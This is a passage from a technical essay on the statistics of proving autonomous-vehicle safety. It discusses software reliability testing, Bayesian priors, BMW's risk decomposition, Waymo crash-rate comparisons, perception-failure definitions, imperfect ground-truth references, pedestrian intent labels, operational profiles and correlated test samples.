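Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that some software is small and fast enough for the required number of tests to be manageable. His team at the British defence ministry's research laboratory had built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service. The environment ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. Showing with 99% confidence that the software fails at most once in a million runs takes 4.61 million tests, which one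 core could finish in four hours. A program whose inputs are three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has only 134 million possible inputs, so a computer with 32 cores could try them all in less than four hours.

He also argues that refusing to estimate software reliability does harm. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, the mechanical part fails with probability 10⁻², and another component, which has no backup, fails with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low failure probability for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the component without a backup appear to be the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and the engineers should be working on the pair instead. They could see this from an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten.

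Tests of pedestrian detection are harder to run than Ashmore's because there are far too many possible images to try them all, and without an exact specification of a pedestrian, engineers cannot check the results automatically as his team did. Engineers can quickly replay recorded drives through new software, but someone first has to record each encounter on the road and establish the ground truth.

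Ashmore accepts that continuously running software is harder to test. For a target of one failure in a million hours, his 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which he says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Butler and Finelli had already made an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach even their extreme target in 16 days. Such testing suits emergency systems that rarely act, such as reactor protection, much better than a car's cameras.

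### Starting from partial knowledge

Bayesian inference can combine a test with the maker's other evidence, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which means the assessor has to state how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Hardly anyone knows that much. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the features of the prior that evidence supports. Many priors share these features, so the assessor updates all of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

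For example, suppose that before any test a maker is 90% sure that its car causes at most a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The human rate is p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and a tenth of that is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁹. The maker has no opinion about how the other 10% of its probability is distributed over rates above ε.

The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, because a car at that rate is the least likely of the good cars to pass a test without deaths. It puts the remaining 10% just above p*, where an unacceptable car is most likely to pass. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers is then at least

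0.9 e^(−εn) / (0.9 e^(−εn) + 0.1 e^(−p*n))

This reaches 95% when n = ln(19/9) / (p* − ε), or about 76 million miles. The maker has apparently saved 200 million miles.

Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete 76 million miles without a death 44% of the time, so the test is weak. It is enough only because the maker starts out 90% confident and needs to reach 95%. If the maker should have started at 50%, the same result would bring it to only 68%, and reaching 95% would take 300 million miles.

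The 90% could come from the maker's record with earlier cars. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose n previous products all met their target. For someone with no other information, the probability that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The maker would need eight successes to reach 90%, and all eight cars would have to be similar enough to the new one to count. The maker would also have to know that each car met the rate ε, which would take 2.75 billion miles without a death per car to show by driving, and no maker has such a record.

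The prior could also come from an analysis of the design, and the result would then depend on that analysis's assumptions. Zhao and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can sometimes give enough confidence from limited data, but only if the prior properly represents what the assessor knows.

With a weakly specified prior, a single death during the test also reduces the reported confidence to zero. The worst prior is then the one that puts the 90% on cars that never kill anyone. The death rules out all such cars and leaves only the unacceptable ones. To prevent this, the maker also needs evidence for a lower limit on the failure rate, for instance that no car on public roads can be entirely free of fatal crashes.

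### How BMW combined its evidence

BMW faced the problem with its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but has to take over on request. Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety framework behind the system's approval, use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove safety by driving the finished car. They instead divide the car and its surroundings into parts that can be measured with less data, and calculate the risk from those. The numbers in their examples are illustrative and not BMW's own.

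The analysis starts from a safety target called a positive risk balance. For each level of injury severity, the system must cause injuries at a lower rate than human drivers in the same kind of traffic, with an added safety factor. In the analysis's example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the limit before the safety factor is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Engineers then list hazardous scenarios and give each a share of this budget. For a short-lived scenario, the injury rate is

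λ_injury = λ_scenario × p_behaviour × p_collision × p_injury

One scenario is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane, hidden until the car ahead steers around it. In the example, data from customers' cars show that this happens once in 50 hours. A collision is certain if the system does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow one death in a billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million:

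p_behaviour = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Under the framework's formula, estimating such a low probability would take about two million failure-free encounters. That formula gives an average rather than an upper bound, and a bound at 95% confidence would take six million. Collecting that many encounters is infeasible, whether by waiting for them on the road or staging them on a test track.

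The solution is redundancy. Radar, camera and lidar each watch for obstacles separately, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In another example, Werling and colleagues suppose that the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

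p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to give the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. The calculation is less cautious than the bounds in the SIL table. Replacing each average with a 95% upper bound raises the result to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

The estimate depends on the sensors failing independently. If glare or spray made all three sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, the true figure would be about 100 times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters could easily include no such miss. Butler and Finelli object to the same assumption when engineers make it about separately written programs. Werling and colleagues treat independence as a first approximation, then model shared influences such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors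 detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

The full method simulates encounters by drawing speeds, positions, detection distances and braking errors from distributions fitted to fleet data and track tests. For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters give a probability of severe injury of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The engineers in the example find that most of the risk comes from passing a queue at speed. They limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the next lane, which brings the estimate within the risk budget.

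Werling and colleagues state what the calculation leaves out. They know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. They exclude crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. They also exclude ordinary software bugs, because they see no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability. Instead, they rely on the development practices in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and on experience that these practices keep bugs rare enough. BMW also monitors the cars in use. A team examines every emergency stop in which the system ends the drive and halts the car, and the team can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

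The framework allows a quantified argument from a realistic amount of data, but the result is an estimate that depends on a model, not a bound that holds whatever the causes of failure. A missing scenario has the same role here as the unlisted causes r in the brake-valve inequality.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's driverless cars have now covered distances that were far out of reach when Kalra and Paddock wrote. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by the company's own researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares their rates with benchmarks the researchers derived from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. The results reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running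 Out of Arguments* include 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

A newer comparison from outside the company is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers used crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was not engaged, which left 736. After reading the crash descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of these crashes to the police. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

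Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. If the only source of error is random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

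The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds some uncertainty, but probably not enough to overturn the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the same kind of reports by a similar standard, and the model classed 27% as reportable. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose to match that share, the crash rate would still be about 61% below the human rate. Even if IIHS had missed as many crashes as it counted, the rate would be 37% below the human rate.

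Injuries are harder to compare because a robotaxi often has nobody in it. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless cars that crashed. Among the more serious crashes in his data, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty seats reduce the number of people hurt, but they are not evidence that the car perceives its surroundings well.

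Towing is also a poor measure of crash severity, because operators tow an automated car whenever it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

The best figures for serious injuries come from Waymo itself. Over about 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026, it reports 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its benchmark predicts, or 47 fewer. This implies about three such crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, the interval is wider, but it still runs from about 82% to 99% fewer if the benchmark is right.

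The next table compares these distances with the testing required for each kind of event. The human rate for police-reportable crashes comes from the areas and years in the IIHS study, the serious-injury rate comes from Waymo's figures, and the death rate is Kalra and Paddock's national average.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event for a bound at that rate | Events expected from human drivers in 220.6 million miles |
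|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 | 740,000 | 900 |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.23 | 13 million | 50 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 2.4 |

The data are sufficient to determine whether Waymo's cars have fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in these cities, and very probably whether they have fewer serious ones. They are not yet sufficient to compare death rates. Even if nobody had died in any crash over the 220.6 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would have had a 9% chance of the same record. The national average is also a doubtful benchmark for city streets because it includes fast rural roads. In addition, Waymo changed its software over those miles, so they were not all driven by the same system.

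### Why later evidence cannot justify the release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when it had almost none of these miles. The record since then is good evidence about the cars, but nobody had it when deciding whether to let them drive without a person at the wheel. If the cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have killed an average of one person in the first nine million miles. The company would presumably have stopped, and its data would have been just as informative about the cars' safety.

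Judging release decisions by later records also introduces a selection effect. A company with many crashes is likely to withdraw, so long records come mostly from companies whose cars turned out well. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Waymo's competitor Cruise, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

A maker can collect test miles before release with a safety driver on board. This protects the public, but the crash count then reflects the driver's interventions as well as the car's performance. If the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, engineers have to work out what the car would have done alone. They can do this for a single near miss, but the answer rests on a simulation instead of an observed outcome.

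Waiting for certainty also has a downside. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until large numbers of automated cars are on the road. Releasing them early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them.

One compromise is to release cars in small steps, so that the miles driven in each step provide evidence for the next. The steps would have to be small if the maker had no other evidence. After t₀ miles without a serious failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of driving another t₀ miles without one, and a 91% chance (1/1.1) of driving another tenth of t₀. The initial miles still need their own justification, from supervised driving, component tests and calculations like BMW's.

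Small steps also help only if someone can tell when to stop. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and of those in the study, only Waymo voluntarily published its driverless mileage.

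## What counts as a failure of perception or intent recognition

All of these calculations start from a count of failures. Even to count crashes, researchers have to judge which ones are serious enough to include. Perception errors are harder to count, because most have no visible effect on the road and engineers disagree about which ones matter.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian 0.3 seconds late. At 50 km/h the car travels 4.2 metres in that time, and it needs 14 metres to stop. If the report comes when she is 26 metres away instead of 30, the car can still stop. If she has stepped into the lane and the report comes at 11.8 metres instead of 16, the car hits her at about 19 km/h.

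A test may miss a delay in detection entirely. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the choices that testers make, often without writing them down, before they can count hits and misses. One choice is which time stamp to give the detector's output. If testers date the output to when the sensors took their measurements, the result excludes the software's computing time. The tracking benchmark of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, works this way. It also compares the output with the reference only twice a second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds from another cause has a 40% chance of falling between two comparisons.

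Suppose the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian. Testers can record a correct detection with the wrong class, or they can record two errors, a missed cyclist and a false detection of a pedestrian. The nuScenes rules require them to record two errors. The effect on the car's driving depends on how the rest of the software uses the label. If it predicts movement from a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it will predict that the cyclist moves 2.8 metres in two seconds, when at 5 metres per second she will move 10. But if it uses her measured speed and keeps a greater distance from pedestrians than from cyclists, the error makes the car leave her more room.

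The last case is a man standing behind a wall, hidden from every camera on the car but visible to a drone overhead. Testers who use the drone's pictures will record a miss, while testers who label the car's own images will not know he is there. Neither count is obviously right. Hoss points out that the detector may not need to report anyone if the planning software already assumes that somebody could be behind the wall. But if the man walked behind it in plain view a second ago, testers might reasonably expect the tracker to keep tracking him.

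### One test log, four failure rates

Suppose a test of 10,000 encounters produces 100 events like these. The table shows how many count as failures under each of four rules. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Number | Strict label rule | Lenient label rule | Planner rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 0.3 seconds late | 40 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cyclist labelled as a pedestrian | 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
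| No report of a person behind a wall | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No report of a visible person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Failure rate | | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 833 | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the strict label rule, testers compare the outputs with a drone's record at the time they reach the planner and require the correct class. Under the lenient rule, they label the car's own images, ignore the class and backdate the outputs. Both rules are easy to apply because they require no knowledge of the rest of the car, but neither separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. The lenient rule gives a low failure rate but leaves out nine of the twelve errors that matter for planning.

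Label rules can also penalise useful detections. If the detector draws a box around only the rear end of a long truck, the centre of the box may be more than two metres from the truck's centre. Under the nuScenes rules, this counts as both a miss and a phantom, even though the rear end is the part the car behind must avoid.

Under the planner rule, an error counts if it could make the car do something dangerous. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes several versions of this rule. One uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving. A safety-critical miss occurs when RSS classifies the real situation as dangerous but classifies the situation as the software perceives it as safe. A safety-critical ghost is the reverse, such as a phantom pedestrian who makes the car brake hard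 in front of a truck. Another version, called incurred severity, compares the worst harm that could follow from the car's action with the worst that could follow if it had perceived the scene correctly. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) calls a sensing failure meaningful only if it prevents the car from complying with such a safety model.

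Counting only dangerous errors comes closest to what a safety claim about perception needs, but the count then depends on the planner. After even a minor update to the planner, engineers may have to work out again which errors were dangerous. A formal model avoids this because it applies to every planner that obeys it, but the count then depends on the model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one such model, and in 2021 Hoss and colleagues knew of no demonstration of the RSS definitions on real data.

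The harm rule counts only collisions. Collisions are what the public cares about, and testers rarely overlook them, but they are so rare that a test needs far more encounters. They also depend on luck, since a pedestrian the car has not noticed may stay on the kerb or jump back. Testers therefore have to choose a rule knowing that the more common failures are harder to recognise. They should choose it before the test, because a supplier who picks a rule after seeing the log can report any of the four rates.

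### Where the reference comes from

To apply any of these rules except the harm rule, testers need to know what was really on the street. The most they can have is a reference, which Hoss and colleagues define as an approximation of the ground truth from a better perception system than the one under test.

The most common reference is a set of human labels. People draw boxes around objects in the recorded data, usually with help from software that uses earlier and later frames. If they work from the car's own images, they miss whatever its camera could not capture, such as a pedestrian hidden by glare.

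People also overlook what is visible. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had experts check images from several widely used datasets. The original labels omitted 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, two sets of street scenes. The KITTI figure is inflated because it includes areas that the dataset's makers deliberately marked as "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators, the missing ones amounted to 3.6% of the original labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. Even the KITTI rate, about one missing object for every 42 labels, is far too high to support a claim about one failure in 10,000.

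Penquitt and colleagues then relabelled the images. Several people searched each one in turn, and at least 11 judged the class of each object. This cut the omissions to 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. It also changed the detectors' scores. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, the detector RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on KITTI, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first of six. The detectors that lost most there had been trained on the original labels and had probably learned what the labellers tended to leave out. The rankings were largely stable on the other datasets.

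Labels can also give the wrong class. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a 2025 survey of driving datasets, describes a cyclist labelled as a walking pedestrian, so a detector that correctly reported a cyclist would be scored as wrong. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of error in the industry's labels, with causes including ambiguous instructions and poorly synchronised sensors.

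Careful labelling is affordable for modest claims. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?* that labelling one image takes 5 to 90 minutes and costs about €0.78 to €22.50. Labelling one image for each of 30,000 encounters would therefore cost between €23,000 and €675,000. But they calculate that testers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that perception errors cause at most a twentieth as many deaths as human drivers do. These would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

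Better sensors can replace some of this work. A drone can record what parked cars hide, though not what is under treetops or bridges, and its recording has to be aligned with the car's in space and time. In Hoss's own test, which covered only cars in good weather, misalignment added an error of about 0.1 metres and imperfect synchronisation another 0.14. For a pedestrian half a metre from the lane, the two errors together could equal about half that distance. Errors in a sensor's angle matter more for distant objects. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 40 metres away by 0.7 metres.

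On a test track, engineers can get excellent reference positions by giving each participant a satellite receiver, which is accurate to a few centimetres in the open. Pedestrians have to carry theirs in a backpack, which changes how they look to the car's sensors. Engineers can also stage dangerous encounters repeatedly, but each one takes a lot of work, and artificial rain may not behave like real rain.

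The cheapest proposal is to identify perception failures by a majority vote among the car's sensors. If radar and lidar both detect a person and the camera does not, the engineers record a miss by the camera. A fleet could do this over billions of kilometres without human labellers. However, if all three sensors miss the same person, the engineers record no miss because the sensors agree.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a more refined comparison to study lane-keeping systems, which show drivers whether they detect the lane markings. Nobody knew how visible the markings really were in each of the 39,800 seconds of driving, so the researchers compared the display with the confidence of a separate vision system and the driver's steering. They used a statistical model to estimate how often each signal was right from how often each combination of signals occurred.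 By this estimate, the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, compared with 80% for the separate vision system.

The model assumes that the three signals err independently given the true state of the markings, and the data cannot test this assumption. Three yes-or-no signals have eight combinations, whose shares supply seven independent numbers. All seven are needed to estimate the model's seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds and two error rates for each signal. If both vision systems miss the same faded stretch of road, the model counts their agreement as evidence that the markings were clear.

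### How an imperfect reference weakens the bound

Let q be the share of failures that the reference reveals. If the detector fails with probability p, testers record a failure with probability qp in each encounter. After n independent encounters without a recorded failure, the zero-failure formula therefore applies to qp instead of p, which gives

p ≤ −ln α / (qn) ≈ 3 / (qn) at 95% confidence

The bound is therefore 1/q times as high as with a perfect reference. With a reference that revealed only 47% of failures, like the display in the lane-keeping study, 30,000 encounters with no observed failure would support a bound of one in 4,700 instead of one in 10,000. A bound of one in 10,000 would require about 64,000 such encounters.

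Veterinarians use the same formula to show that a region is free of a cattle disease, with the sensitivity of their diagnostic test in place of q. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches …* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that veterinarians follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. This removes false alarms but does not find infected animals that tested negative. Engineers who review every recorded miss can likewise correct those that were not real, but they will not find misses that nobody recorded.

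Evaluators can easily overestimate q if they confuse it with the share of objects that have labels. Suppose a test includes 900 pedestrians who are easy to see and 100 who are small or partly hidden. The detector misses 9 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. All the easy ones have labels, but only 20 of the hard ones do, including 10 that the detector missed. The labels therefore cover 92% of the pedestrians but only 19 of the 59 misses, so q is 32%. This pattern is realistic, since the objects Penquitt and colleagues found missing from the original labels were mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together.

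Testers also have to know q, or at least a lower limit for it. In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) showed that testers cannot always reach the confidence level they want without very strong assumptions about how they detect errors. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the labellers cannot see exactly the failures that the detector makes, even a very bad detector has at least a 2% chance of passing, and no number of further encounters can raise the confidence above 98%.

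One way to estimate q is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. If they find all of 100 planted errors, the zero-failure formula gives a q of at least 97% with 95% confidence. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may be harder. Penquitt and colleagues tested programs that search for faulty labels and had done well on artificial errors. On the real errors in Cityscapes, the best program found 44%, and 72% of its alarms were false.

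Errors in the reference can also make correct outputs look like failures. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and the reference wrongly indicates a miss once in 1,000 encounters. In a million encounters, the test would record about 1,010 misses, of which only 10 are real. The number of false misses varies by about 32 by chance from test to test, so the count barely distinguishes this detector from a perfect one. Engineers can re-examine all 1,010 cases with better evidence, which is far less work than re-examining a million. But if the reference instead omits one pedestrian in 1,000, all 10 real misses could be among the 1,000 people it omits, and the test would record none of them for engineers to re-examine.

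*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how such false alarms make it harder to confirm that a region is free of disease. Health officials want to establish with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of a population have a tapeworm disease, using a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 2% of healthy people. If they test 500 people in a region without the disease, they have only a 33% chance of being able to declare it free of the disease. If they test 5,000, the chance is 98%.

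### Why intent has no ground truth

Better sensors can improve the reference for a pedestrian's position, but not for her intention. She may be undecided about crossing, change her mind, or wait to see whether the car slows down. If she steps out after it slows, her action does not show what she intended three seconds earlier.

Many datasets use the action as the label anyway. For *NightSteps* (2026), a night-time benchmark for "crossing intention", labellers marked the video frame in which each pedestrian began to cross. They excluded people walking along the pavement parallel to the car. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) uses recordings of people walking among automated shuttles in virtual reality. A sample has the label "cross" if the person walks above a certain speed for long enough during the next second, and "yield" otherwise.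 Someone who wanted to cross but let the shuttle go first therefore counts as having intended to yield.

The Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) dataset labels a pedestrian's intention to cross separately from whether they actually crossed in front of the car. To label intention, human observers watched short clips that ended before the critical moment and judged whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. Their combined votes give each pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, which *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) divides into three equal ranges: no intention to cross, unsure, and intention to cross.

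The two labels often differ. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) describes an extended version of the dataset, with 1,410 pedestrians labeled as intending to cross and 432 labeled as not intending to. The 2025 dataset survey reports that 1,322 did not cross. If both counts cover the same 1,842 people, at least 890 seemed to want to cross but did not cross in front of the car. Many presumably waited for it to pass. A program that predicted "crossing" for everyone would be correct for 77% of them when scored against the observers' labels, but for at most 28% when scored against what the pedestrians did.

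Observers do not always agree about a pedestrian's intent. In *PSI* (2021), a dataset with more than 300 target pedestrians, annotators disagreed about whether some pedestrians intended to cross. They also disagreed about when an intention seemed to change, and some pedestrians did change their intentions while interacting with the driver. A high score against such labels shows that the software agrees with most observers, but all of them may be wrong about a pedestrian who then steps out.

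### Guaranteeing a probability instead

To avoid a collision, the car needs to know where the pedestrian may be in the next few seconds, whatever she intends. The software can give a probability that she will step out, without deciding what her intention is. For instance, the model in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) gave a probability of 0.40, with high uncertainty, for someone who had paused near parked cars. Whether or not this person crossed, the outcome could not show that 0.40 was wrong. But if the model gives 0.40 to 1,000 pedestrians, about 400 of them should cross. If the same holds for every probability the model gives, the model is calibrated.

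A supplier could then claim, with 95% confidence, that when its software gives a pedestrian less than a 1% chance of stepping out within two seconds, at most 1% of those pedestrians do so. If 80 people step out in 10,000 such encounters, the upper bound is about 0.96% and the claim holds. A calibrated probability is a better basis for a guarantee than a right-or-wrong verdict on intent, because testers only have to see who stepped into the road, which is much easier to establish than what anyone intended.

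As well as calibration, the supplier has to show that the software gives a low probability of crossing to most people who stay on the pavement. Otherwise the car will brake for nearly everyone. A program that gave every pedestrian in PIE a 28% probability would be about right on average, but useless to a car because it would not distinguish people who cross from people who don't.

A pedestrian's chance of stepping out also has to be very low before a car can safely ignore it. If a car passes 20 pedestrians an hour, each with a 1% chance of stepping out, and ignores them all, one will step out unexpectedly about every five hours. Showing that at most one ignored pedestrian in 100,000 steps out takes 300,000 encounters in which none does, which is again the problem of testing for rare events.

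Finally, the probability that a pedestrian steps out depends on what the car does, so a claim should specify the car's behaviour, for example by assuming that it keeps its speed. Testers can check such a claim only in encounters where the car did keep its speed, and in most of those the software gave a low probability. When the software gives 0.40 and the car brakes, nobody learns what the pedestrian would have done if it hadn't. Overcautious predictions can therefore go uncorrected, but testers can still see the dangerous error, a low probability for someone who then steps out.

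## Whether the tests represent actual use

Even testers who record every failure correctly can get the wrong failure rate. The calculation also assumes that they draw their tests from the operational profile, that the trials are independent, and that the system in service is the one they tested.

### How often each condition occurs

A robotaxi's operational design domain may include day and night driving without specifying whether 5% or 50% of the car's encounters with pedestrians will happen at night. Zhao and colleagues describe an operational design domain as an operational profile without the distribution.

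The distribution matters whenever the failure rate differs between conditions. Let θᵢ be the failure rate in condition i, and let wᵢ be the share of encounters in actual use that happen in that condition. The overall failure rate is

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier tests a pedestrian detector in 100,000 independent encounters, mostly by day because its test drivers work office hours. The robotaxi company carries many of its passengers in the evening.

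| | Test encounters | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90,000 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 60% |
| Night | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 40% |

The supplier counts 19 failures in 100,000 encounters, or one in 5,263. Weighted by actual use, the rate is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046, or one in 2,174. The detector will fail 2.4 times as often in service as in the test.

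An error in the shares of day and night encounters also changes the result. Each percentage point that moves from day to night adds nine failures per million encounters. If 50% of the company's encounters happen at night instead of 40%, the failure rate is 20% higher than the company calculated.

Reweighting raises the upper bound by a larger factor than it raises the estimate. If the supplier ignores the difference between day and night, its 19 failures support a bound of one in 3,600 at 95% confidence. To reweight, it can calculate a separate bound for each condition at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The bounds are about one in 5,270 by day and one in 540 at night, which gives a weighted bound of one in 1,180. The supplier ran too few night tests for a condition that makes up 40% of actual use. If it had split its encounters equally and found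 the same failure rates, the bound would have been about one in 1,500. Testers can therefore test difficult conditions more often than they occur, as long as they reweight the results. If they don't know how much use happens by day and how much at night, they can claim the night bound of one in 540 for any mix of the two.

Reweighting cannot make up for a condition that nobody tested. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in snow and the supplier has no evidence about snow, it has to allow for a failure in every such encounter, so its bound on the overall failure rate cannot be lower than one in 1,000. Conditions that nobody has listed are worse, because their share of encounters is also unknown. The tests within each condition also have to be representative. Night tests on lit shopping streets provide little evidence about the kind of unlit road on which the Uber car killed a woman in Tempe.

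Makers of ordinary cars have managed without an operational profile. Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, explains that these manufacturers test a limited set of example situations with a test driver. They assume that if the test driver copes with these, anyone with a driving licence will cope with the rest. The licensing rules rely on abilities that people have gained over years on the roads as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers. Without a driver, the manufacturers' assumption no longer justifies the short list of tests. Wachenfeld knew of no valid method for testing the same abilities in a machine.

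A new service has no trip records from which to calculate the shares, so it has to estimate them from other data, perhaps taxi records. But its passengers may travel at different times and to different places than taxi passengers do. Zhao and colleagues consider estimating the distribution an open problem, partly because new roads and roadworks keep changing it.

Researchers who compare crash rates face the same difficulty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites the RAVE checklist, under which they should match crashes and mileage by geography, road type and operating conditions. Jang took his data on human drivers' crashes from a national sample, which includes many roads where automated cars do not drive. So he also reweighted the sample to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive, and the main differences in crash types remained.

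### A million images from a thousand drives

Suppose testers take 1,000 images from each of 1,000 drives and find no errors. If the million images were independent trials, they would support an upper bound of one error per 334,000 images.

But errors tend to come in clusters, for several reasons that Salako and Zhao (2022) describe in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The inputs that make a program fail often resemble one another, and a system's surroundings usually change gradually, so a system that meets one such input is likely to meet more. A car that turns into a low sun may face it for the next ten minutes. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely.

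Statisticians measure this clustering with the within-drive correlation ρ. It is 0 if errors in images from the same drive are independent, and 1 if the images in a drive are either all right or all wrong. If the result for a single image has variance σ², the average over m images from one drive has variance

σ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With independent images it would be σ²/m. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so N images give only as much information about the average error rate as

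N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With a correlation of just 0.1, it is 1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 9,900. By the zero-failure formula, 9,900 independent images support a bound of about one error in 3,300, which is a hundred times weaker than the first figure.

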